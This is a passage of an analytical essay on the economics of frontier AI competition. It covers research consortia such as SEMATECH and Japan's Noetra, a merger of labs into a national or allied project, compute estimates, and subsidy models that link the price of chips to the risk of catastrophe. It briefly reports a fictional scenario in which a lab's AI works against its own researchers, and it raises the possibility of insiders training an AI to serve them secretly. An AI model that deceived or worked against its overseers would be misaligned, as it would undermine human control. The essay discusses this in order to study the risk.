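SEMATECH borrowed partly from Japan's 1976–1980 project on very large scale integration (VLSI), the packing of many transistors onto one chip. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin cite the Japanese project as an example of companies that share early research and remain rivals in the market. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, dates the project from 1975 to 1985 and puts its budget at 130 billion yen, 22% of it public. All the major Japanese chipmakers took part and afterwards led the world.

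That sequence made the project famous, but it is weak evidence that the consortium caused the success. Sakakibara found no clear link between research consortia and the competitiveness of Japanese industries. Research managers, in 398 survey responses, mostly described modest, somewhat intangible benefits, such as better-trained researchers.

Statistical studies of many consortia at once are more informative. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), a working paper published in a journal the next year, Branstetter and Sakakibara used company data on research spending and patents. They found that frequent participation in government-sponsored consortia raised members' research spending and research productivity. Sakakibara reports that each extra project a year was associated with 4% to 8% more patents per dollar of research.

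The spending result is the weaker of the two. In Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Supplemental Materials* (1998), which cover 1983 to 1989, each extra consortium a company joins is associated with 1.4% to 1.9% more research spending when the comparison includes differences between companies, but the effect is close to zero when each company is compared only with itself over time. The higher estimate may reflect that companies that spend heavily on research also join more consortia. The patent result holds up better under the same test, at about 2.3% more patents per consortium, although the margin of error still just includes zero.

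Differences in the mix of consortium members may explain why the Japanese and American findings differ. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, followed 155 Japanese companies that joined a consortium and 112 similar ones that did not, each for up to 13 years. Joining a consortium whose members all came from one industry cut a company's research spending by 34%. Joining one with highly varied members raised it by 38%, and the average consortium raised it by 13%. Sakakibara attributes the increases to learning. A camera maker working with an electronics company has to do its own research to use what it learns, while two chipmakers that already know the same things can share research costs.

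SEMATECH's members all made chips, so a fall in their spending fits this pattern. Frontier AI labs are also very similar to each other, so a consortium of them would probably save money on the shared work.

Whether shared research would produce much is harder to predict. Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 Japanese consortia in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* They found that consortia produced more patents in the targeted field when members worked on similar technologies and when the research was basic, and somewhat fewer when members sold competing products. AI labs work on similar technologies, but they also compete for the same customers.

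### What AI labs duplicate and what they guard

The most expensive work that labs duplicate is pretraining, the long run in which a model learns to predict text and code from enormous amounts of data. One shared base model could replace several of these separate runs, and each lab could then train it further in its own way.

But pretraining is also central to what labs sell. They guard both the weights, which are the numbers a training run produces, and the methods that let them get more out of each chip. A lab that thinks its base model is better than its rivals' gives up an advantage by sharing it.

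Data preparation is easier to split into shared and private parts. Labs start from much of the same public material, and each separately removes spam, repeated pages and dangerous content. One cleaned collection could serve all of them. Labs would still want to keep private their licensed data, the exercises they commission from experts, and the proportions in which they mix their training data.

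Safety evaluation is the work labs have most readily shared. It includes testing whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it or help someone build a biological weapon. Every lab can use a good test, although each must still run it on its own models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that labs test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to one another, and exchange methods for making models behave as intended, partly to avoid duplicating work.

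Rival AI companies already share some research. In a 2025 trial, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though Felstead notes that few details are public. Worries about antitrust law discourage labs from cooperating more.

Labs are most willing to share the work that uses the least compute, which limits how much a consortium can save them. If safety work takes 5% of a lab's compute, as Gan assumes, halving it would free only 2.5%. Sharing pretraining would save much more, but rivals have the strongest reasons to refuse that.

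### How quickly results spread

In the two-firm model, the effect of joint budgets on research depends on whether β is above or below one half. Nobody has a good measurement of β for frontier AI. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1990), a short correction to their original article, D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect more spillover from general research than from specific applied work, and more when firms sell similar products. Frontier models are fairly similar, and many ideas about how to train them are general.

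Staff carry knowledge between labs when they change jobs. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired away one of Apple's AI engineers with a pay package worth over $200 million. Such pay mostly reflects a person's ability, but an experienced researcher also knows which experiments failed at the last company. Sakakibara argues that Japan's consortia mattered partly because researchers there rarely changed employers, so companies had few other ways to learn from one another. If so, a consortium of American AI labs would increase sharing less than the Japanese ones did.

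Rivals can also learn from a company's product. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which can transfer some of its abilities for much less than the original research cost. Even without distillation, a release shows competitors what is possible and gives them a target. Chipmakers can hide more inside their factories. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, cite earlier estimates that most knowledge of chip production stays within the company, although a significant part spreads. A lab can limit distillation by restricting access to a model or delaying its release, but it loses revenue by doing so.

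The small gaps between labs are consistent with high spillovers, but one would also expect small gaps if several companies with similar talent and chips made the same discoveries independently.

Timing probably matters more for AI than it does in the model. In most industries, a method that reaches a rival after nine months counts as having spilled over almost completely. But if a six-month lead is enough to win the prize, that method arrives too late to affect the race. For general methods, β is probably above one half over a year or more, and below it over the few months that separate the leading labs.

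The model implies that labs would do more general research, whose results would soon spread anyway, if they funded it jointly. Each lab now has less reason to pay for this research because its competitors can use the results, and a shared budget would remove that disincentive. Joint funding could therefore both reduce duplication and speed up AI.

### Japan's joint AI company

Japan now has a state-backed company that pools AI work, although its members are not frontier labs. According to News On Japan's *Four Companies Form New Firm for Domestic AI Development*, SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony founded the company, Japan AI Foundation Model Development, in April 2026, with smaller investments from two steelmakers and the country's three largest banks. The South Korean newspaper Asia Today, in *日 'AI 국가연합' 출범*, put each founder's stake at 10%. SoftBank and NEC were to develop the models, and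 Honda and Sony were to apply them to products such as cars, robots and games.

The company has since become Noetra. In June the industry ministry chose it for up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) in support over five years. Noetra gets 387.3 billion yen in the first year, and the rest depends on progress, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026).

By Noetra's formal launch on 16 July, 44 companies had invested. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026), in *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」*, reported that the state would pay for about 27,500 Nvidia chips, most likely for a computing centre in Sakai, near Osaka, due in 2028. Noetra planned to present its first model by the end of March 2027 and offer its models widely to Japanese companies. It wants AI that can run robots and factories by 2030.

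Noetra's president described its purpose as bringing together Japan's scattered AI research and giving the world a third option besides American and Chinese systems. It does pool research, because SoftBank and NEC would otherwise have built models separately. But most of the other investors are future users of the technology, and they come from many industries. Noetra therefore resembles SEMATECH less than it resembles the varied consortia in which Sakakibara found higher research spending. It doesn't reduce the number of rivals that OpenAI or Anthropic face, and it may eventually become one, though it focuses on robotics, which is some distance from their main business.

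### More safety or more speed

If a consortium of frontier labs freed a tenth of the compute its members use for capability research, that would be 5% of a lab's total compute under Gan's assumed shares, enough to double its safety work. But the lab could instead use that compute to make its models more capable. It would have much the same reason to hurry, because its rivals and the prize would be unchanged.

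SEMATECH members appear to have kept part of their savings as profit. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members' return on sales rose by five to seven percentage points relative to other chipmakers, though they considered this estimate imprecise. They found no clear change in investment. A lab that expects a large reward for being first would be less likely to keep its savings as profit.

A consortium's effect on the race also depends on its priorities. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a plan that aimed, among other things, to shorten the time between new generations of chip technology. This made sense for an industry trying to stay ahead of foreign competitors, and faster chips posed no danger comparable to AI's. A government that founded an AI consortium to stay ahead of other countries would probably also want new generations of AI to arrive sooner.

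Sharing can also make new projects worthwhile. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must both complete the same preliminary work before either can start its own project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the preliminary work costs 60, each company's own project costs another 30, and each project brings in 80. Working alone, each company would lose 10, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each makes a profit of 20, so both go ahead. In AI, a shared base model could likewise allow a company to compete at the frontier when it cannot now afford to.

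Shared results also help weaker labs catch up and, as in Vickers's close races, that could make the competition over everything else more intense.

A consortium that worked only on safety would avoid some of these problems. Its members would need to agree on contributions, as SEMATECH's did with their 1% of sales, because each lab would otherwise be tempted to let the others pay. They would also need a way to stop a lab from cutting its own safety work once the consortium took over part of it. SEMATECH placed no limits on what its members spent in their own laboratories.

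## Merging the labs into one national project

The members of a consortium still compete with one another. If a government merged them into one national project, they would have no domestic rivals, and a single management would control all their chips. The project might also pull further ahead of foreign competitors. It is less clear that the project would develop AI more slowly, because extra compute helps a lab whether it wants to hurry or wait.

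### Three labs' compute in one pool

Gan does not model a merger, but his equation for the pace of progress makes it easy to work out what pooled compute would allow. In simplified form it is

pace = φ × √(xK)

where K is a lab's compute, x is its research share, and φ measures how much its current models help with research.

This illustration uses Gan's equation but is not one of his results. Suppose three equal labs each have one unit of compute and put half of it into capability research. After a merger, the project has three units. If it keeps the 50% research share, it puts 1.5 units into research, three times what each lab did, and moves √3, or about 1.73, times as fast as each lab did. To match the old pace, it needs only 0.5 units, or 16.7% of its compute. That frees one unit, a third of the total, for other uses.

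Gan's formulas for danger and safety knowledge extend the illustration:

| Arrangement | Research share | Safety share | Months taken | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate labs racing | 50% | 5% | 18 | 75% |
| Merged, same research share | 50% | 5% | 12.5 | 85% |
| Merged, same pace, freed compute goes to customers | 16.7% | 5% | 18 | 75% |
| Merged, same pace, freed compute goes to safety | 16.7% | 38.3% | 18 | 36% |

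The fast project saves only 5.5 months because it does its later work sooner, when it has fewer chips. In the last row the safety share is nearly eight times as large, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so safety knowledge builds up only 1.9 times as fast.

The table probably makes merging look too dangerous. Gan's safety formula depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount, so the table leaves out any benefit from giving the merged project's safety researchers three times as many chips. The table also keeps his main assumption that three labs are together no more dangerous than one lab working at the same pace. Merging makes caution easier, but it could still either halve the risk or raise it, depending on how the managers use the compute.

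In Gan's model, a lab with no rivals would choose caution, but a national project would probably still have a foreign rival. Hadshar and Davidson, at Forethought, point out that speeding up can give a country more room to slow down later. In the illustration, the fast project gains 5.5 months on a foreign rival that keeps to its old schedule. It could use all of that time to pause just before developing the most dangerous systems. It would then finish after 18 months, like the separate labs, but would have spent more of those months at the stage when the models are most worth studying.

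Hadshar and Davidson are not sure a government would pause. If it had merged its labs to beat China, pausing might be harder to defend politically, however long its lead. China might also change its schedule.

### A fictional merger

AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has a branch in which merging compute provides more time. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it shows in detail how it might. The leading American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of a Chinese lab, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best AI is working against them, and a joint committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. The company eventually shuts the system off and trains a weaker one whose reasoning people can read, and it loses its lead as a result.

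The president then invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He uses it to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again with the safer models.

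In this story, OpenBrain becomes cautious before the merger, and the merger gives it more time to be careful. That time runs out. When superintelligence arrives a few months later, some people beg for longer to check it, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

The writers chose events that would lead to a good outcome, a task AI 2027 describes as harder than writing the other ending, and they do not recommend the branch as a plan. By July 2026 one of them, Thomas Larsen, was backing a different proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

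### How much compute a national project could gather

The labs in the illustration are equal and bring only their own chips. A real project might also get public money and take chips from outside the labs. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that such a project could manage a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

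Berg and Ho estimated in two ways how large a training run a national project could carry out. The first estimate is based on spending. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% of American GDP during the Apollo programme, which would be $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at that level, with a fifth going on things other than hardware, and chips that give 30% more performance per dollar each year. A 100-day run on those chips would use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For the second estimate, they project Nvidia's sales forward and assume that the project takes over most of the AI chips in the United States. It would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

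That many chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power if they were all in one place, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Berg and Ho think the government could find that much power. Energy companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the project take priority. Even so, the project would need roughly seven data centres the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which was the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's September ranking of data centres put Colossus 2's computing equipment at 946 megawatts.

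The comparison with private runs is rough because labs rarely publish how much compute they use for training. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of trends is for Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the same summary, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest private runs in late 2026 use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the national project's run would be about 40 times larger. By the end of 2027, growth in private runs would narrow the gap to about eightfold.

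Most of that gap could come from consolidation. Berg and Ho calculate that putting existing compute under one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest single project, with no extra power or money. They think this alone would bring future training runs forward by about a year. It would also roughly double the pace of research at a given level of capability, by Gan's square-root rule.

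Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* supports a similar figure. It estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Merging all five would therefore have given the project at most three to five times OpenAI's compute. That would not be enough to reach 27 million chips, so the project would also have to take compute from cloud companies and their customers, who would presumably object more than the labs' shareholders.

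The 2027 date now looks optimistic. Berg and Ho's budget runs for three years, and no such project had started by December 2026, although one could still take over chips that private companies bought in the meantime. They also warn that a war over Taiwan might prompt a project but would also cut off the supply of new chips. Labs normally work up to a much larger training run through a series of smaller ones, each of which takes time no matter how many chips are available.

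### How much racing would remain at home

Hadshar and Davidson expect a single Western project to mean less racing at home, "but maybe not a lot less". Teams inside the project could still compete, for example over whose design gets the next big training run. This would probably be milder than competition between companies, since a manager who oversees two teams can stop both, and the losing team does not go out of business.

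Their other two reasons are that regulation might have made the separate labs less reckless without a merger, and that competition also does some good. Labs look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove these pressures along with the harmful ones.

The argument from regulation looks weaker than it did in 2024. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, describes an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 that invites companies to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. Companies can refuse. In May, Trump had been due to sign a version with a 90-day window, but he cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg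 and the investor David Sacks phoned him to argue that it would slow American labs in their competition with China.

One episode does not prove that regulation must fail, and a pre-release review would not have limited how fast labs train models. But Hadshar and Davidson list weak regulation as one way they could be wrong. If the realistic alternative to a merger is several labs under voluntary rules, a merger would reduce domestic racing more than they expected.

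### The objection from concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because of the power it would give to whoever ran the project. The project would have more resources than any lab has now, and no outside company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also be closer to the president, because the White House would no longer have to divide its attention among several labs.

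The public would probably also get worse access to AI. Competing companies have to sell good systems quickly and cheaply, whereas a single project could keep its best ones to itself. In the worst case, a few insiders could use those systems to seize control of the country. They might train the AI to secretly serve them, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover it.

A government could design the project to limit these dangers. For example, the government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market must sell its products to survive, but a project with a monopoly would do so only while the policy remained in force, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the policy.

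They conclude, with a great deal of uncertainty, that centralising is "probably net bad". They think how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field believe. Someone who accepted the 75% in Gan's main scenario could agree with everything they say about power and still prefer a merger, provided the project really would slow down.

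### The case for an allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for a form of merger that tries to address the worry about power. The United States, allied democracies, and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would form a partnership, share the cost of very large computing centres, and train frontier models there. The American government would probably have the final say, but the allies could object or withdraw.

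The partnership would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining labs. Belfield's proposal would not ban private frontier training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it. When the partnership had finished with the chips, it would pass them on to licensed organisations. Private developers could join, train smaller models, or build products on the partnership's models.

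In Belfield's view, companies hurry because of their competitors, their shareholders and their limited cash, and they do not bear most of the cost if something goes wrong. Allied countries and their companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so the partnership would have a clear lead and could afford to test its systems properly. It would also be difficult for one leader to take a reckless decision in secret when several governments were involved. He ranks three kinds of project, with 1 as the best:

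| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield's rankings are one researcher's judgments, and he acknowledges that the field has no consensus on them. Even if correct, they are not a good argument for a purely national merger, which he ranks as worse than today's companies on harmful racing because other states may fear it and race in response. He ranks his preferred option last on feasibility.

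A weakness of the gradual approach is that a lab expecting to join the partnership in a few years may rush to get as far ahead as it can beforehand to negotiate better terms.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to merge the labs, but describes what a careful government project would need. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. Developers would have to show that their work was safe before moving to the next stage. Senior leaders and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause. A separate team, with no responsibility for managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

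Warnings would also have to reach leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for this is CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they cannot do it safely. This may be the hardest feature to secure, because a government would most likely have founded the project to build AGI first. A merger does not automatically provide any of these features, and most of them would be useful in a private lab too.

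### Keeping the labs in investors' hands

A government could reduce the number of labs without owning any of them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

Bostrom prefers this to nationalisation partly because it relies on company and property law, which already exists and which powerful people want to protect. He also thinks it would be fairer. The United States has 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would leave out everyone else. Share ownership is also very unequal, but less so. He puts its Gini index, where 1 means one person owns everything, at 0.90 to 0.92. An American state project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal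 stake.

Foreign investment in AI companies could ease the race among states somewhat. China could buy part of an American company and share in its profits, which it could not do with a secret government project. Bostrom concedes that this would not persuade rivals to abandon their own efforts today, though it might make those efforts less urgent.

Bostrom's proposal deliberately leaves open whether companies would keep racing. He accepts that a leading lab may need to pause at a critical point, and that it can't do so safely if a less careful competitor is just behind. If that is the main danger, the government could license a single company and require the others to merge with it, while investors kept their shares. Otherwise, several companies could continue to compete. The government could therefore end the domestic race without nationalisation, but Bostrom's plan would do so only if the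 government also chose the single-company version.

That version would have some of the same problems as a state monopoly. Bostrom argues that a company and a government could each block the other, which spreads power more widely than a project under the security services would. This check is only as strong as the government's promise to leave the company alone, and American politics in 2026 has moved away from such a promise. Buntz reports that Senator Sanders's plan for public stakes would take the shares through a one-time 50% tax, which is close to what Bostrom wants governments to rule out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that foreigners would not trust an AI company that the American government partly owned. If he is right, even a friendly public stake could discourage the foreign investment the model depends on.

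### Bureaucracy, lost variety and new labs

Belfield admits that his partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with its allies and Lockheed Martin, and which became notorious for delays and overspending. A slow project would not necessarily be good news for people who worry about racing, because bureaucracy slows safety research too, and a project that was late and over budget could come under pressure to skip tests.

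One project might also try fewer ideas. As an invented example, suppose three labs are each working on a different method of controlling advanced AI, and each method has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 66%, compared with 30% if a merged project backed only one method.

Separate labs do not get the full benefit of this variety, though. If each deploys a powerful system with its own method and shares nothing, all three methods have to work, and the chance of that is under 3%. The best arrangement would be one project that funded all three methods and used only a method it had shown to work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar, with a separate team for each line of safety research. Belfield fears that a large project would drift towards a single approach to training models, and that nobody outside it would then be able to show that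 the approach was wrong.

Strict security might also drive staff away. Belfield expects that a frontier project would need security like that of secret government sites to keep out foreign spies. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, tell investigators about their finances and drug use, and get permission to attend a conference abroad. Some sites admit only citizens. He thinks rules like these would make it much harder for AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and would slow research.

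A researcher who dislikes one lab today can move to another. After a merger, a researcher who wanted to leave would have to quit the field, go abroad or start a new lab, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. Investors might well fund a new lab. Hadshar and Davidson note that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. If the national project kept its best models from customers, a new company would face even less competition.

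Researchers who left the national project to start a rival company would struggle mainly to get compute. If frontier training costs hundreds of billions of dollars and the project has first claim on new chips, they cannot compete, however good they are. Belfield's plan relies on this, and he says the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread across many sites removed the need for huge clusters. Some researchers could then leave the project and restart the domestic race.

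## Public money for competing labs

Governments that fund AI usually leave the companies separate, so the effect on the race depends on what the money changes for each lab.

The most direct effect of public money is to make inputs cheaper. A lab with free chips can do more capability research, more safety research or both. Public money can also increase the reward for winning. In a dissertation on federal procurement, Cioaca (2025) writes that American research contracts often carry an implicit promise of later production contracts. A company may therefore put more of its own money into a small research contract than the contract alone would justify.

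Funding also shows companies what the government wants. When a government announces a programme to beat another country, labs can reasonably guess that it will oppose rules that would slow them down. A lab considering a delay then has less hope that the law will make its rivals wait too. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are also scarce, so a lab that spends public money on them raises their price for everyone else.

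In Gan's formula, the effect of public money depends on whether a lab must win to get it. With three labs, doubling the prize raises the racing hurdle from 8.3% to 10.8% a month. Doubling the value each lab has whether or not it wins lowers the hurdle to 5.8%, because the prize is then a smaller part of what a lab stands to gain.

### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when a government or a cloud company changes the price of compute. In their model, each lab buys compute and splits it between performance (X) and safety (Y):

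- performance = B × X^β
- odds of avoiding a disaster = A × Y^α ÷ performance^θ

Odds of 9 (nine to one) mean a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. B and A measure how productive compute is for each purpose, and β and α measure how quickly results grow as a lab uses more compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and is zero if a more capable system is no harder to make safe.

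A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every lab loses an amount d. In the main version any lab can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

Suppose compute gets cheaper and a lab doubles its spending on both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^α, but the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). The odds improve if θ is below α/β and get worse if θ is above it. Labs in the model can also change how they split their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find that, when the labs are identical, the same condition determines whether cheaper compute makes everyone safer or less safe.

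For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that a lab needs four times the compute to double its performance. If a lab with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster quadruples both kinds of spending, its chance rises to 85% when θ is 0.5 but falls to 74% when θ is 1.5.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. This is mildly reassuring about everyday misbehaviour, but it is weak evidence about systems more capable than the people checking them. If control gets much harder at that level, general subsidies for compute are likely to increase the danger.

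### Subsidising one lab

A government could instead favour a single lab. Jensen and colleagues find that the government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving that lab cheap enough compute. Its rivals then invest less because they have little chance of catching up, so the favoured lab can spend heavily on safety and still win comfortably.

However, the subsidy may have to be enormous. The table applies the paper's equations to invented numbers for two equal labs. α and β are 0.5, θ is 1.5, and each lab would lose half as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. Without a subsidy, each lab has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster.

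| Who gets cheaper compute | Price paid | Favoured lab's chance of winning | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Full | – | 19.0% |
| Both labs | Half | – | 20.1% |
| One lab | Half | 56% | 19.3% |
| One lab | A tenth | 69% | 18.6% |
| One lab | A hundredth | 82% | 15% |
| One lab | A thousandth | 89% | 11% |

Halving one lab's price slightly raises the danger. Cutting it to a tenth reduces the danger only a little, because the other lab still has a 31% chance of winning and keeps trying. At a thousandth of the price, the other lab cuts its spending on performance by nearly two-thirds. A government that offered such terms would have more or less chosen a national champion, with many of the problems of a merger.

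With the same numbers, doubling the prize raises the probability of disaster from 19.0% to 23.5%, about four times the increase from halving everyone's compute price. A larger prize gives labs more reason to buy compute and makes the loss from a disaster smaller relative to the reward for winning. If this model is roughly right, governments should worry more about offering labs contracts than about giving them chips.

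Jensen and colleagues point out that the benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the labs wanting only to win. A lab that also wants advanced AI as soon as possible would use some of its subsidised compute to go faster, even with no rival close behind. Several frontier labs seem to want this.

A lab that falls behind a subsidised rival might not give up. When the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* pace themselves, the firm behind always develops at full speed. It adds no danger until it catches up, so a subsidy that gave one lab a clear lead would bring only temporary relief from the race.

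### Choosing which lab to help

Most real subsidies are far too small to end a contest, so it matters who gets them. Jensen and colleagues compare the effects of giving different labs half-price compute, beginning with two labs that differ only in how well they turn compute into performance. If θ is low, both labs are willing to invest in safety, and it is better to help the weaker one, because helping the stronger one mainly pushes the weaker one to invest less in safety. If θ is high, close competition makes both labs neglect safety, and helping the stronger lab eases the pressure on it. At still higher values, the best policy is to subsidise neither.

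Subsidising the more careful of two labs can reduce overall safety. Suppose one lab thinks a disaster would be worse than its rival does. If a subsidy puts that lab ahead, the rival cuts safety to stay competitive, and the careful lab may not be able to add enough safety to make up for this. If the government subsidised the less careful lab instead, that lab would feel less pressure to rush, and the careful one would keep up most of its safety work even while falling behind. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the less careful lab is the safer choice for many parameter values.

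The intuitive choice, helping the lab that takes safety more seriously, is always better if the other lab thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the labs' views are closer, helping either one can be better. The leading American labs all publicly treat control of advanced AI as a real problem, so they probably fall in this unclear range, and a modest grant to the one with the best reputation for safety might achieve nothing.

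These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, because Jensen and colleagues could not prove them in general. Each lab in the model also makes a single decision and cannot enter or leave, so the model leaves out the further effect a subsidy would have if it allowed a new lab to enter.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the number of labs also determines whether extra money raises the risk of catastrophe. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because firms spend some of the resources on safety. It raises the risk when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, above which AGI has a negative expected value for firms.

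Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments might therefore limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. A government that instead funds a crowded industry first, hoping that mergers will follow, could increase the danger in the meantime.

A government would also have to know whether its industry was above or below the critical size. That depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which experts disagree about. Jensen and colleagues' condition depends on how hard safety is to achieve, so a government could meet one model's condition for a safe subsidy and fail the other's.

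### Whether public money adds to private research

These models assume that cheaper inputs lead labs to do more. In practice, a company might use a grant to replace money it would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. If the grant leads the company to spend more of its own money, the effect is called crowding in.

It is hard to tell which happens by comparing funded and unfunded industries, because governments may pick industries that are already thriving or struggling. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) avoids this problem by using military budgets. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change a country's defence research budget, and these changes have little to do with any one industry's prospects. Some industries, such as aerospace, depend on that budget much more than others, such as textiles. The paper uses the budget changes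 and each industry's dependence on defence money to predict public research funding in 26 industries in developed countries over 23 years.

They found that when an industry got 10% more public research money, its companies spent 5% to 6% more of their own on research the next year, an effect known as crowding in. The margin of error is wide, from about 1% to 9% for their preferred estimate. Among the 12,539 French companies they also followed, a 10% increase in a company's subsidies raised its own research spending by only 1.2%, with a margin of error that just includes zero. One possible reason for the smaller figure is that research at one company prompts research at others, which only the industry figures include.

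By the industry estimate, an extra public dollar adds about $6 of private research on average. The French estimate is €0.85 for each euro. In American aerospace, where the state pays for much of the research, Moretti and colleagues' own figures for 2002 imply only 64 cents per dollar. *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott 2025) describes an older study of American data that found 27 cents for each dollar of federal research contracts. So public money seems to increase private research spending, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

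Public money might lead companies to spend more themselves. It can pay for a laboratory that they also use for their own projects, produce knowledge that makes further research worthwhile, or help companies that cannot borrow enough. The first two effects apply to AI labs, since a cluster of chips can serve both public and private projects. The third applies much less to the leading American labs, which have had little trouble raising money, but it may matter a lot for a small lab or one in a country with less private investment.

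Moretti and colleagues also checked whether expected weapons sales could explain the result. Military spending on things other than research had no clear link with private research, which suggests that expected sales alone do not explain it. This doesn't rule out the implicit promise Cioaca describes, because that promise comes with research contracts in particular.

Extra research spending can go partly to higher pay for scientists instead of more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research money goes on salaries and that the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. Using American wage data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effect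 of research funding may therefore be 30% to 50% too high.

As a rough illustration, a 5.6% rise in private spending would then buy only about 4% more research. Companies without public money would do less research, because they would have to pay their staff more. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that get no federal money but still have to pay electrical engineers the higher wages.

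Moretti and colleagues found some evidence that public money raises the number of research workers more than their pay, but the estimates from their more reliable method were too imprecise to be conclusive. They also studied broad industries, whereas in frontier AI a few hundred people have experience that others cannot quickly gain, even with more funding. A large subsidy for AI labs would probably raise those people's pay considerably. That would waste public money, but it would also mean the subsidy sped up AI development less. It could slow unfunded rivals by raising their costs, though this would mainly hurt small labs.

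### The Genesis Mission

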